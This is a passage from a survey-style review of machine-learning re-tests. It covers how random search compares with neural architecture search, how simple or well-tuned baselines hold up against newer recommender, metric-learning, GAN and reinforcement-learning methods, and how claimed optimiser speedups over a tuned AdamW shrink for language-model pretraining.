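Differences between laboratories are larger still. Yu and colleagues' random architectures from the DARTS image space averaged about 96.5% accuracy, half a point less than Yang and colleagues' average for the same space. Some difference in how the two groups drew or trained the networks therefore mattered more than any search method's lead over random sampling in that space, so a table of CIFAR-10 scores from different papers cannot rank these search methods.

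A narrow spread in design quality limits what any search can gain, but the search methods might also be missing good designs. To separate these two possible explanations for the weak results, researchers need a search space in which they know the quality of every design.

### Spaces with every architecture evaluated

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) was the first public dataset of this kind. It covers 423,624 different cells, each trained on CIFAR-10 several times, and records more than five million trained models. A researcher can look up a cell's score in milliseconds, so repeating a search hundreds of times takes little compute. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) does the same for a smaller space of 15,625 cells, with results on several datasets. Such tables can only cover small spaces. According to Lindauer and Hutter, a later benchmark for the DARTS image space includes results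 from about 60,000 trained architectures and uses a statistical model to predict the scores of the others.

The designs in NAS-Bench-101 vary far more in accuracy than those in the DARTS space. Yu and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 90.9% with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Some designs, such as those whose only operation is pooling, hardly learn. Random sampling is a poor strategy here because it draws many bad designs before it finds a very good one.

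Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, ran random search 600 times in this space. Each search drew 2,000 cells and kept the one with the best validation score from a single training run. The chosen cells averaged 93.66% test accuracy. Choosing the best validation score among all cells in the space would average 94.18%. The cell with the highest test accuracy reaches 94.32%, but even the validation scores of every cell do not reliably identify it.

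The gap of 0.52 points is more than twice the standard deviation of architectures in the DARTS image space, and closing it would remove about 8% of random search's errors. Guided methods closed much of it. One of them, regularised evolution, which repeatedly makes small changes to good designs and discards the oldest ones, averaged 93.97% after 2,000 models. Results for both random search and regularised evolution varied by about 0.25 points between searches, so comparing one run of each would give the wrong winner about one time in five.

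Wen and colleagues' own method did even better. It trains 172 random cells, fits a model that predicts accuracy from a cell's structure, applies it to many untrained cells, and trains only those with the best predictions. After training about 1,000 models, it roughly equalled the search with complete validation data. The method has a clear advantage over random search because it learns from results.

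### Why weight sharing weakens the search

ENAS, DARTS and NAO usually failed to find the good cells in NAS-Bench-101, and did much worse than evolution or the predictor. In Yu and colleagues' test, the best cell from ten ENAS searches ranked 96,939th of 423,624, in the top 22.9%. The chance that ten random draws would all rank lower is (1 − 0.229)¹⁰, or 7%. That chance was 24% for DARTS and 62% for NAO.

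Yu and colleagues traced the failure to weight sharing. They ranked architectures by their scores with shared parameters and again by their scores after separate training, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was about 0.2 in NAS-Bench-101 and practically zero in a space of 32 small recurrent cells, so a search method that learns from the shared-parameter scores is learning mostly from noise. A tau of 0.2 means that the scores put only 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

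When Yu and colleagues instead gave ENAS and NAO scores from training each architecture separately, the chance of beating ten random draws rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. This comparison favors the two methods, because they could look up many scores while the random draws remained untested. Still, it indicates that the weakness was in the evaluation method rather than in guided search itself.

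These results also fit Li and Talwalkar's. If shared weights contain a little information about image networks and almost none about recurrent cells, random search with weight sharing should beat early stopping slightly on CIFAR-10 and not reliably on the Penn Treebank. Its six searches on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% error, against 3.03% for early stopping. Its two results on the Penn Treebank were perplexities of 55.5 and 56.5, against 56.4 for early stopping.

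### Larger spaces and recent comparisons

Random search falls further behind guided search in large, varied spaces where good designs are rare. White and colleagues cite experiments in such spaces where random search did badly. One is *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), which compared an efficient guided search with random search in three progressively harder spaces of image networks for phones. In a similar space of about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ designs, Wen and colleagues found that their predictor chose clearly better networks than random search over 256 trained models.

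Recent results are still mixed. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compared random search with regularised evolution on six tasks, using the same space, starting architecture and training recipe. Each method won on three tasks, which the paper attributes to a high proportion of strong designs in the space. *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) found an advantage for guided search on networks that recognise emotions from images of the eyes. Random sampling did worst, the best of 100 random designs did better, and guided search did best. But the random search used shared parameters to pick the best of its 100 designs, so its lower score may partly reflect a poor evaluation method.

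Shukla, Sinha and Hamid's survey, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), reports that methods which optimise the architecture and the parameters together, as DARTS does, generally beat methods that sample designs, in both accuracy and efficiency. However, the survey compares results from existing studies, which can differ in search space and training recipe as well as in search method.

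Two recent papers apply the same test to AI systems built around a language model. *RAISE* (2026) tuned systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. With 20 evaluations per method, 11 of 12 guided methods beat the average of three random searches, by modest margins. *AutoMem* (2026) searched for ways to give an AI agent a memory. Most of its ten random designs scored below the 65.0% that the agent achieved with no memory, although the best reached 69.7%. The design chosen on a small batch of tasks scored only 63.0% on the full benchmark. Random search could still find a good design there, but only by evaluating each candidate on the full benchmark.

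### Designs outside the space

In the DARTS search spaces, random search comes close to guided search because experts had already chosen a skeleton, operations and training recipe that make nearly all the possible designs perform well. The small differences between designs are hard to measure, and weight sharing obscures them further. Rearranging these cells is therefore unlikely to produce very large improvements, at least on CIFAR-10 with the usual recipe.

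The training recipe also limits what can be concluded about designs within the search space. Every design was trained with the same hyperparameters, and in Li and Talwalkar's experiments these were the ones Liu and colleagues had tuned for the architecture that DARTS found. A design that needs a different learning rate or dropout rate would look worse than it is, as the LSTM did before Melis and colleagues retuned it. Searching over architectures and hyperparameters together could rank the designs differently, but it would take far more compute.

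These experiments provide almost no evidence about designs outside the search space. Every random draw from the 2.6 billion recurrent cells is a recurrent cell with eight nodes and four possible functions, so the search could never produce a Transformer. White and colleagues make the same criticism of cell-based spaces in general, that restricting the search to the cell speeds it up but makes highly novel designs hard to find.

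On Penn Treebank, a hand-designed LSTM in Li and Talwalkar's comparison reached a perplexity of 54.4, better than any of the searched cells. Its advantage came from its output layer, which mixed several probability distributions over the next word instead of using one. None of the cell searches could have found this improvement, because they all kept the output layer fixed. Li and Talwalkar expect that the same change would have improved their best cell too.

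## Re-tests in image generation, recommendation, graph learning and reinforcement learning

The LSTM comparisons and the cell searches both concern neural network structure, so weak baselines might be peculiar to that kind of work. Researchers have run similar re-tests in fields that use other methods and data. Some new methods lost their advantage entirely, others kept a smaller advantage or kept it on only one benchmark, and a few kept most of the lead their inventors had reported.

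### How often published baselines are too weak

A graph is a set of items with links between them, such as papers and their citations or atoms and their bonds. A graph neural network makes predictions by passing information along the links. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% reported a significantly worse score for at least one method than another paper had already recorded for it.

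The extraction program first merges names, so that "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" all count as the graph convolutional network, a standard baseline. It then checks whether a better score on the same dataset was available when the paper came out. If both scores have a standard deviation, Ritzert applies Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, at the 5% level. If only one does, the difference counts as significant when the other score lies outside that score's 95% confidence interval. If neither does, any difference counts as significant.

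The 67.1% figure sounds worse than it is, because a single outdated score is enough for a paper to be counted. Of the individual results with a comparable earlier value, 16.8% were significantly worse than that value. At that rate, if results were independent, a paper with six such comparisons would have a 67% chance of containing at least one significantly worse result (1 − 0.832⁶).

Some of Ritzert's choices raise the count. He does not correct for the number of comparisons, and a popular baseline has many earlier scores, any of which may be lucky or come from a version with extra parts. But the program found only about 64% of the valid results in ten papers he checked by hand, so it must have missed some better scores, which lowers the count.

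In 38.5% of the cases, the better value closed at least half the gap between the baseline's reported score and the best score of any method on that dataset. On Peptides-struct, a dataset of molecules, the paper that introduced the benchmark understated the performance of the graph convolutional network. A later re-test put this simple network at the top of the ranking. Until then, the gains of graph transformers, a newer and more elaborate design, had looked larger than they were.

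Some graph benchmarks can hardly register progress at all. A multilayer perceptron is a plain network that ignores the links, and on an old dataset called Cornell its best recorded score beats every other method in 57.3% of the papers that use the dataset. (Some of those papers came out before that best score did, so their authors could not have known it.)

An outdated baseline score does not settle whether the new method is better. For that, someone has to run both.

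### Recommenders against simple methods

Recommender systems use people's past choices to predict what they will choose next. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 deep-learning methods for this task from four leading conference series and could reproduce the results of seven. They compared these seven with simpler methods. One recommends the items most similar to those a person has already chosen, another looks for people with similar tastes, and a third uses a three-step random walk between people and items. The simplest recommends the most popular items to everyone. For each simple method with adjustable settings, an automatic tuner chose them using 35 trials.

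Six of the seven deep-learning methods often lost to a simple method. Collaborative memory networks, from 2018, were not the best method on any of the three datasets used in their original paper. On one of them, Epinions, they placed the right item among their top five suggestions for 42% of people, while a list of the most popular items did so for 54%. The original paper had not included that list as a baseline.

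SpectralCF, another method from 2018, beat the simple methods on only one dataset, the MovieLens film ratings, and only with the split into training and test data that its inventors supplied. On that split, it found about 50% more of the relevant items than the best simple method. On two other datasets it lost to every simple method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that popular films were far more concentrated in the supplied test data than a random split would make them. When they split the ratings again at random, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the relevant items with 20 suggestions, compared with 29.1% for the best simple method and 18.5% for the list of popular films.

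Neural collaborative filtering, a widely used baseline for later papers, did well on MovieLens but not on a second dataset. Its hit rate on MovieLens was 54.9%, compared with 49.2% for the best simple method. But SLIM, a linear model from 2011, reached 55.9% once tuned. Later papers that beat only neural collaborative filtering therefore hadn't shown that they improved on SLIM.

Mult-VAE, which trains a network to compress a person's choices and reconstruct them, kept its lead. It beat the best simple method by 10 to 20% in every configuration. On the Netflix ratings, it found 26.3% of the relevant items with 20 suggestions, compared with 25.5% for a tuned SLIM. With 50 suggestions, it found 41.4%, compared with 40.0%. The two were level on a measure that gives more credit to items near the top of the list. The original paper had claimed a lead of only about 3%, and that claim held up better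 than the others largely because the paper had included SLIM, a strong baseline, in its comparison.

A larger study by the same group, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that conceptually simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 reproducible neural methods.

### A smaller gain in metric learning

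Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart, for example so that a shop can find the product in a customer's photograph. The methods differ mainly in the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The contrastive loss, from 2006, looks at pairs of images:

$$L=[d_p-m_{pos}]_+ + [m_{neg}-d_n]_+.$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between two images of the same class and $d_n$ is the distance between two of different classes. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero, so the loss penalises a same-class pair only if $d_p$ is greater than $m_{pos}$, and a different-class pair only if $d_n$ is less than $m_{neg}$.

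Many later metric learning papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim traced some of the low baseline figures to a 2016 implementation that used only half as many pairs as there were images in each batch. From a batch of 32 images, it would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied these figures. Some also started from a better pretrained network. Switching from one standard network to another raised accuracy on a dataset of bird photographs from 41.1% to 51.1% before any metric learning. Most papers also chose their settings using the test data.

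Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same pretrained network and 50 tuning trials each. They tuned on half of the classes, tested on the other half and averaged ten runs. With the contrastive loss, the nearest neighbour of a bird photograph belonged to the same class 68.1% of the time, and none of the newer methods did better. On car photographs, the contrastive loss scored 81.8% and the best newer method 85.5%. On photographs of products sold online, they scored 73.1% and 76.2% respectively.

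The gains of three to four points on two of the three datasets are real, since the 95% confidence intervals are about half a point or less. Musgrave and colleagues therefore slightly understate the results when they describe the trend over the years as roughly flat. Still, the gains amount to a relative improvement of less than 5%, where papers had claimed more than 100%. The best-performing methods on those two datasets, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

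The tuning covered each loss function's settings but not the network's learning rate or the batch size, which were the same for all methods. One method that did badly with 32 images per batch caught up with the rest at 256. Better settings might therefore have widened some of the gaps.

### Image generators with equal tuning budgets

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell these from real ones. After the first GAN in 2014, many groups proposed other loss functions. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven variants with nearly identical network structures. For each variant and dataset, they ran a random search of 100 trials, then retrained the best configuration 50 times with different seeds.

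They scored the images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns real and generated images into lists of numbers, and the FID measures how far apart the two groups' means and covariances are. A lower FID is better. The table gives the average FID for the original GAN (in its "non-saturating" form) and three variants. The last row shows the FID between two sets of real images, which is roughly the best any generator could achieve.

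| Method | Handwritten digits | Fashion items | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| Real images | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

Lucic and colleagues conclude that no variant consistently outperformed the original GAN. This is right for the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, which generated by far the best faces but much worse digits than the original. It is less clear for the plain Wasserstein GAN, which did at least as well as the original on all four datasets. Its 14-point lead on faces is several times the standard deviation between seeds. Its smaller leads are harder to judge because the 50 repetitions changed only the seed, and a second hyperparameter search might have found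 other settings.

The ranking also depended on the search budget. With few trials, luck in the search outweighed the differences between variants, and a worse variant with many trials could beat a better one with few. A paper that reports only the best FID, without the number of trials, therefore gives readers little basis for comparison.

All the variants scored far worse than real images, which are in the last row of the table. On CIFAR-10 the best variant scored 55.2 and real images score 5.2, so changing the loss function still left a large gap. Lucic and colleagues expected larger networks to improve every variant and perhaps to widen the differences between them. The later benchmark *StudioGAN* (2022), which covers 30 GANs with several network structures, found differences that again depended on the data. StyleGAN2, for example, tended to produce more diverse but lower-quality images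 than BigGAN, and was harder to train when the classes of images differed greatly.

### Random search over policy parameters

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from the current state. In the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, a popular set of benchmarks, the state describes the position and motion of a simulated body, the actions are forces at its joints, and the reward is mostly for moving forward. Around 2017, the leading methods used neural networks as policies. They tried random variations of the actions and made those that preceded high rewards more likely.

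Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a much simpler policy, a table of numbers *M* that multiplies the state to give the action. They varied the table itself and left the actions alone. Their method, augmented random search, works as follows:

1. Set every number in *M* to zero.
2. Draw *N* random tables $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ of the same size as *M*.
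3. For each $\delta_k$, run the simulation once with $M+\nu\delta_k$ and once with $M-\nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number, and record the total rewards $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
4. Keep the *b* directions whose better reward was highest.
5. Move *M* towards the changes that helped:

$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^+-r_k^-\right)\delta_k.$$

6. Return to step 2.

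The number α sets the step size, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in use. Without dividing by $\sigma_R$, the steps for a simulated humanoid would be a thousand times larger after 300 rounds than at the start. The best version also rescales each part of the state to a common range.

Each round of this method starts from the result of the previous one, so despite its name, it is not random search as defined earlier. It is closer to climbing a hill by testing the slope in random directions. The experiment therefore tests whether the tasks need neural networks and elaborate learning rules, rather than whether they need any learning.

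The table shows how many simulated episodes each method needed to reach a fixed reward. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) was a standard method that used a neural network, and natural gradient was another simplified method. The figures for augmented random search and natural gradient are for the best version of each.

| Task | Augmented random search | Natural gradient | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
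| Swimmer | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

Some newer methods kept a clear lead on particular tasks. After ten million simulation steps on HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic had a reward of about 11,500, compared with 5,024 for augmented random search. After one million steps on Walker2d, proximal policy optimization (PPO) had a reward of about 3,500, compared with 894 for augmented random search.

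*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) suggests why such a simple method can compete. In its example, varying the policy means searching 17 dimensions, while varying every action in an episode means searching 6,000. This advantage should shrink as policies get larger and episodes get shorter.

### Seeds and implementations

Mania and colleagues took competing methods' scores from earlier papers and tuned their own method on the same three random seeds they used to report its results. They then ran the tuned method with 100 new seeds. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. At that rate, three runs would all succeed less than 1% of the time, so the settings chosen for Walker2d probably suited the original three seeds unusually well.

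Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, had already shown that results from a few seeds can mislead. They ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different random seeds, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different methods, and a t-test gave *p* = 0.0016. A sound test should produce a value that small only about once in 600 attempts when the settings are identical. The significance was probably exaggerated, because the test covered the whole length of the curves and neighbouring points are not independent. The visible gap between the curves is still a reason not to rely on averages of five runs.

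The choice of code mattered even more. With the same network size, three public implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, and a researcher could reasonably have used any of them as a baseline. Mania and colleagues' lead over TRPO may come partly from a weak implementation. One of the published TRPO scores they beat on HalfCheetah was about zero after one million steps, whereas the best of the three implementations Henderson and colleagues tested reached 1,939 after two million.

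### Random changes to pretrained language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues found few reliable gains from this training in small models, but it did find some, which raises the question of how much of the learning algorithm a real gain requires.

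*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) introduces RandOpt, which makes several thousand altered copies of a pretrained model by adding random noise to all its parameters. It scores each copy on a small set of training problems, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers to each new problem by vote. The noise for each copy is drawn independently, so this is random search in the strict sense.

With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO (a related reinforcement-learning algorithm) and evolution strategies, which resemble Mania and colleagues' method. The tests covered mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

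It is surprising that blind guessing works among billions of parameters. Gan and Isola measured how often it does by the solution density,

$$\delta(m)=P\left[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\right],$$

the probability that random noise ε raises the score *s* of a model with parameters θ by at least *m*. This is the *p* in the formula for random search. It rose steadily with the size of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the helpful changes were specialists that improved one task and harmed others. In a toy version, a small network that had learned to continue many kinds of curve had useful variants all around it, and an untrained network had none. Pretraining had therefore done most of the work before the guessing began.

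*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) points to a related explanation, that useful changes lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. If so, random search is much more likely to find them than you would expect from the number of parameters, as it was with the small policies in the locomotion tasks.

One weakness of the comparison is that running 50 models takes 50 times as much compute as running one, and voting improves scores by itself. Gan and Isola also used repeated answers and a vote for some of the rival methods, but they acknowledge that comparisons with a single answer from PPO or GRPO put those methods at a disadvantage. They also found that part of the improvement, for their method and for some rivals, came from giving answers in the expected format rather than from better reasoning. The rivals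 trained for only hundreds of steps, so the result does not extend to much longer training or much larger models.

A later check found fewer good changes. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) drew 300 random changes for each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on another. On average, only a fifth of the selected changes still helped on the second set, and in six models none did. Most had therefore scored well on the first set by luck. Gan and Isola drew many more changes, which should improve the selection, but a density of good changes measured on a limited set of problems may partly reflect the same luck.

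### Whether re-testers favour the old methods

Re-testers also have an incentive, because finding that an old method was good all along attracts attention. Those who hope for this result may tune the old method harder than the new one.

The recommender study is open to this objection. The simple methods had 35 tuning trials on each dataset, while most of the deep-learning methods used their inventors' published settings. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reply that they used the inventors' own code, data and evaluation, for which those settings should already have been good. For SpectralCF, whose paper gave a single group of settings for all datasets, they also searched for better ones. Still, each new method had to beat the best of several simple ones, which gave the simple methods more chances to win by luck. That could explain a gap like the one on the second dataset, where neural collaborative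 filtering had a hit rate of 70.2% and the best simple method 71.1%, but not a gap of 18.4% against 29.1%.

The studies of GANs and metric learning avoid the problem best, because they gave every method the same number of trials. Some newer methods in both studies kept a measurable advantage on some datasets, whereas six of the seven recommenders kept little or none. This contrast proves nothing, because the fields differ, but it fits the suspicion that unequal tuning made the recommenders look worse than they were. Equal budgets can still favor methods with fewer settings, since a hundred random trials explore three settings more thoroughly than eight. Lucic and colleagues accept this as fair, because anyone who wants to use the method faces the same difficulty.

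How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If a well-tuned old method that needs little compute matches a new one, the new one has not improved on what people could already do. Finding out whether the new one would be better with the best possible settings is a separate task, which requires tuning both until neither improves. 35, 50 or 100 trials may fall far short of that, since Melis and colleagues used about 1,500 for a single LSTM.

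## Optimisers for language models against a tuned AdamW

Tuning two methods until neither improves is hardest for large language models, where a single training run can occupy many processors for days. An optimiser is the rule that decides how each training step changes the parameters. Most developers of language models have used AdamW for nearly a decade. Several papers have presented rivals that supposedly train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and in one case 3 times. Pretraining makes up most of the cost of such a model, so a real twofold speedup would save almost half of it.

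### From AdamW to Muon

Each step starts with a batch of text. The training program calculates the gradient, which measures how fast the error on that batch would rise if a given parameter increased. The plainest optimiser moves each parameter a small distance against its gradient. AdamW also keeps two running averages per parameter. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step *t*, then

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

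and the parameter *w* changes to

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}-\eta\lambda\,w_t.$$

Here $m_t$ averages recent gradients and $v_t$ averages their squares, while $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly these averages change. The learning rate is η, the weight decay is λ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The full rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero.)

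If the gradient stays constant, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, and the parameter moves by about η per step, however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m_t$ stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. The last term shrinks the parameter at every step, by 0.08% if η is 0.008 and λ is 0.1.

AdamW treats every parameter separately, although most of a language model's parameters belong to matrices, tables of numbers that turn a layer's inputs into its outputs. Suppose the gradients for a two-by-two matrix have settled at

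$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, so it moves all four weights by the same amount. This changes the layer's response to the sum of its two inputs but not to their difference, for which the gradient signal is weaker. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes both responses equally, which in this example means moving only the two weights on the diagonal.

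Muon takes the matrix of averaged gradients, $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where Σ holds the strengths of its independent directions, and replaces it with $UV^\top$, which sets every strength to 1. It approximates $UV^\top$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. SOAP, another matrix-based optimiser, rotates the gradients into coordinates in which rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*). SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW. Muon needs less than AdamW because it keeps only one average, but it does more computation per step.

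### Eleven optimisers, tuned separately

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. (This is a different Wen from the one behind the neural predictor.) The amount of training data ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which a 2022 study had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At eight times the ratio, the largest model was trained on 193 billion tokens.

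They found that the usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Many papers had copied its settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Papers on several rivals, including MARS and Cautious AdamW, had used the GPT-3 settings and claimed a twofold speedup, the same as AdamW gained from a better learning rate. An earlier paper by the same four researchers and two others had also used those settings.

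In the first of three tuning phases, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser in six combinations of model size and data. They changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) by more than 0.003. They stopped when no single change helped. In one search for AdamW, a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and smaller batches lowered it to 3.263.

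In the second phase, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or data, in six more combinations. In the third, they fitted a formula to the best values from all twelve,

$$h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-A}D^{-B}+\beta,$$

where *h* is the hyperparameter, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and the other letters fitted constants. The formula gave them settings for the model with 1.2 billion parameters, where a full search would have cost too much to repeat for every optimiser. They did run one for AdamW, and the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss it found. They report no such check for Muon.

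They converted a lower loss into a speedup by estimating how many tokens AdamW would need to reach it. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to match the loss another optimiser reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. This measure is close to a compute-equivalent gain, but it leaves out the optimiser's own computation.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW. On models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimisers were about 1.3 times as fast, and the others were less than 1.2 times as fast on average. SOAP's original claim of a 1.4 times speedup held up best, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately.

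At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP over tuned AdamW fell to about 1.1 times. NAdamW, which only changes how AdamW averages its gradients, did about as well. Muon's lower loss also no longer came with higher test scores. Across ten standard tests, the largest models trained on the most data averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon.

Wen and colleagues fitted another curve to 16 runs, and it predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the basic Chinchilla ratio. The prediction extrapolates from small differences to a model nearly six times the size of the largest one in those runs. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in computation. By that rule, a 1.1-times speedup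 corresponds to a change in loss of about 0.5%, so a slightly wrong learning rate could hide the speedup or make it look twice as large.

### Shared settings and unfinished runs

Many earlier comparisons gave both optimisers the same learning rate η and weight decay λ, but the same value can have a different effect in each optimiser. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW did best with a weight decay of about 0.1 and Lion with about 0.6. Lion uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, so it moves every parameter by the full η at each step, whereas AdamW moves less when recent gradients are inconsistent. Lion therefore tends to need a smaller η. Weight decay shrinks each parameter by a fraction ηλ per step, so a smaller η requires a larger λ to keep the same pull towards zero. A comparison that uses either 0.1 or 0.6 for both optimisers favours the one that does best at that value.

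A comparison can also go wrong if it stops too early. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and as they do, the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times. A plausible reason is that large steps make the parameters jump back and forth around good values, which adds to the loss until the steps shrink. An optimiser that jumps less looks better halfway through, even if it has made less lasting progress. Wen and colleagues also show that changing the weight decay alone can make the loss fall faster at first but level off higher. They recommend comparing only finished runs.

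Even a tuned baseline can mislead if something else in the code is unusual. The Sophia paper claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW with a tuned learning rate. But its code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would be with full shuffling. In the re-test, Sophia offered no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters.

### A benchmark with a different ranking

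Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison at the same time. They trained 2,900 models over about 30,000 GPU-hours and got a different ranking. On their largest model, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS were clearly ahead of Muon and SOAP. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. To reduce noise, MARS corrects each gradient using its change since the last step.

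Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies do not contradict each other about it. Pagliardini is one of AdEMAMix's inventors, so an independent repeat of the result would be useful. The two studies do disagree about MARS, which Wen and colleagues found slower than Muon.

Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains much of the difference. Small batches give noisier gradients because they average over less text, so methods that smooth out noise should help most when batches are small. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on a small model with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Batch size could account for AdEMAMix's success, but it is a poor explanation for the MARS results. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as batches grew, and it came second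 on the 720-million-parameter model with batches of a million tokens.

The learning-rate sweeps are a better explanation. For models of 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues found the best learning rates between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002 on their largest models, largely carried over from smaller models. When Semenov and colleagues swept learning rates on a model with 124 million parameters, SOAP and a version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value tried, so their best rates may be higher. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rate separately for the matrices and for the layer that represents the input words, which improved its results.

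The studies also disagree about long training runs. Wen and colleagues found that SOAP's lead over AdamW grew with more data, but Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW eventually overtook SOAP at 720 million parameters. They mostly tuned on runs near the Chinchilla ratio and reused those settings for longer runs. When they retuned the small model for a run eight times as long, SOAP and Muon came closer to AdEMAMix.

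The original version of Muon was badly configured because it applied no weight decay to the matrices. Semenov and colleagues found that adding weight decay greatly improved results at all three model sizes they tried. Anyone who tested only the original version would have underestimated Muon.

### Tuning rules fixed in advance

These disputes are older than large language models. Choi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the ranking of optimisers changes when researchers also tune the settings they usually leave alone. In 2021 Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig re-tested the optimisers of the time. According to Wen and colleagues, that study found that the best choice depended on the problem and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups.

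Dahl and colleagues published the AlgoPerf benchmark in 2023 to settle the argument by fixing the tuning rules in advance. It measures how quickly an optimiser trains several kinds of network to a set quality. One contest gives every entry the same tuning budget, and the other requires each entry to choose its settings without outside help.

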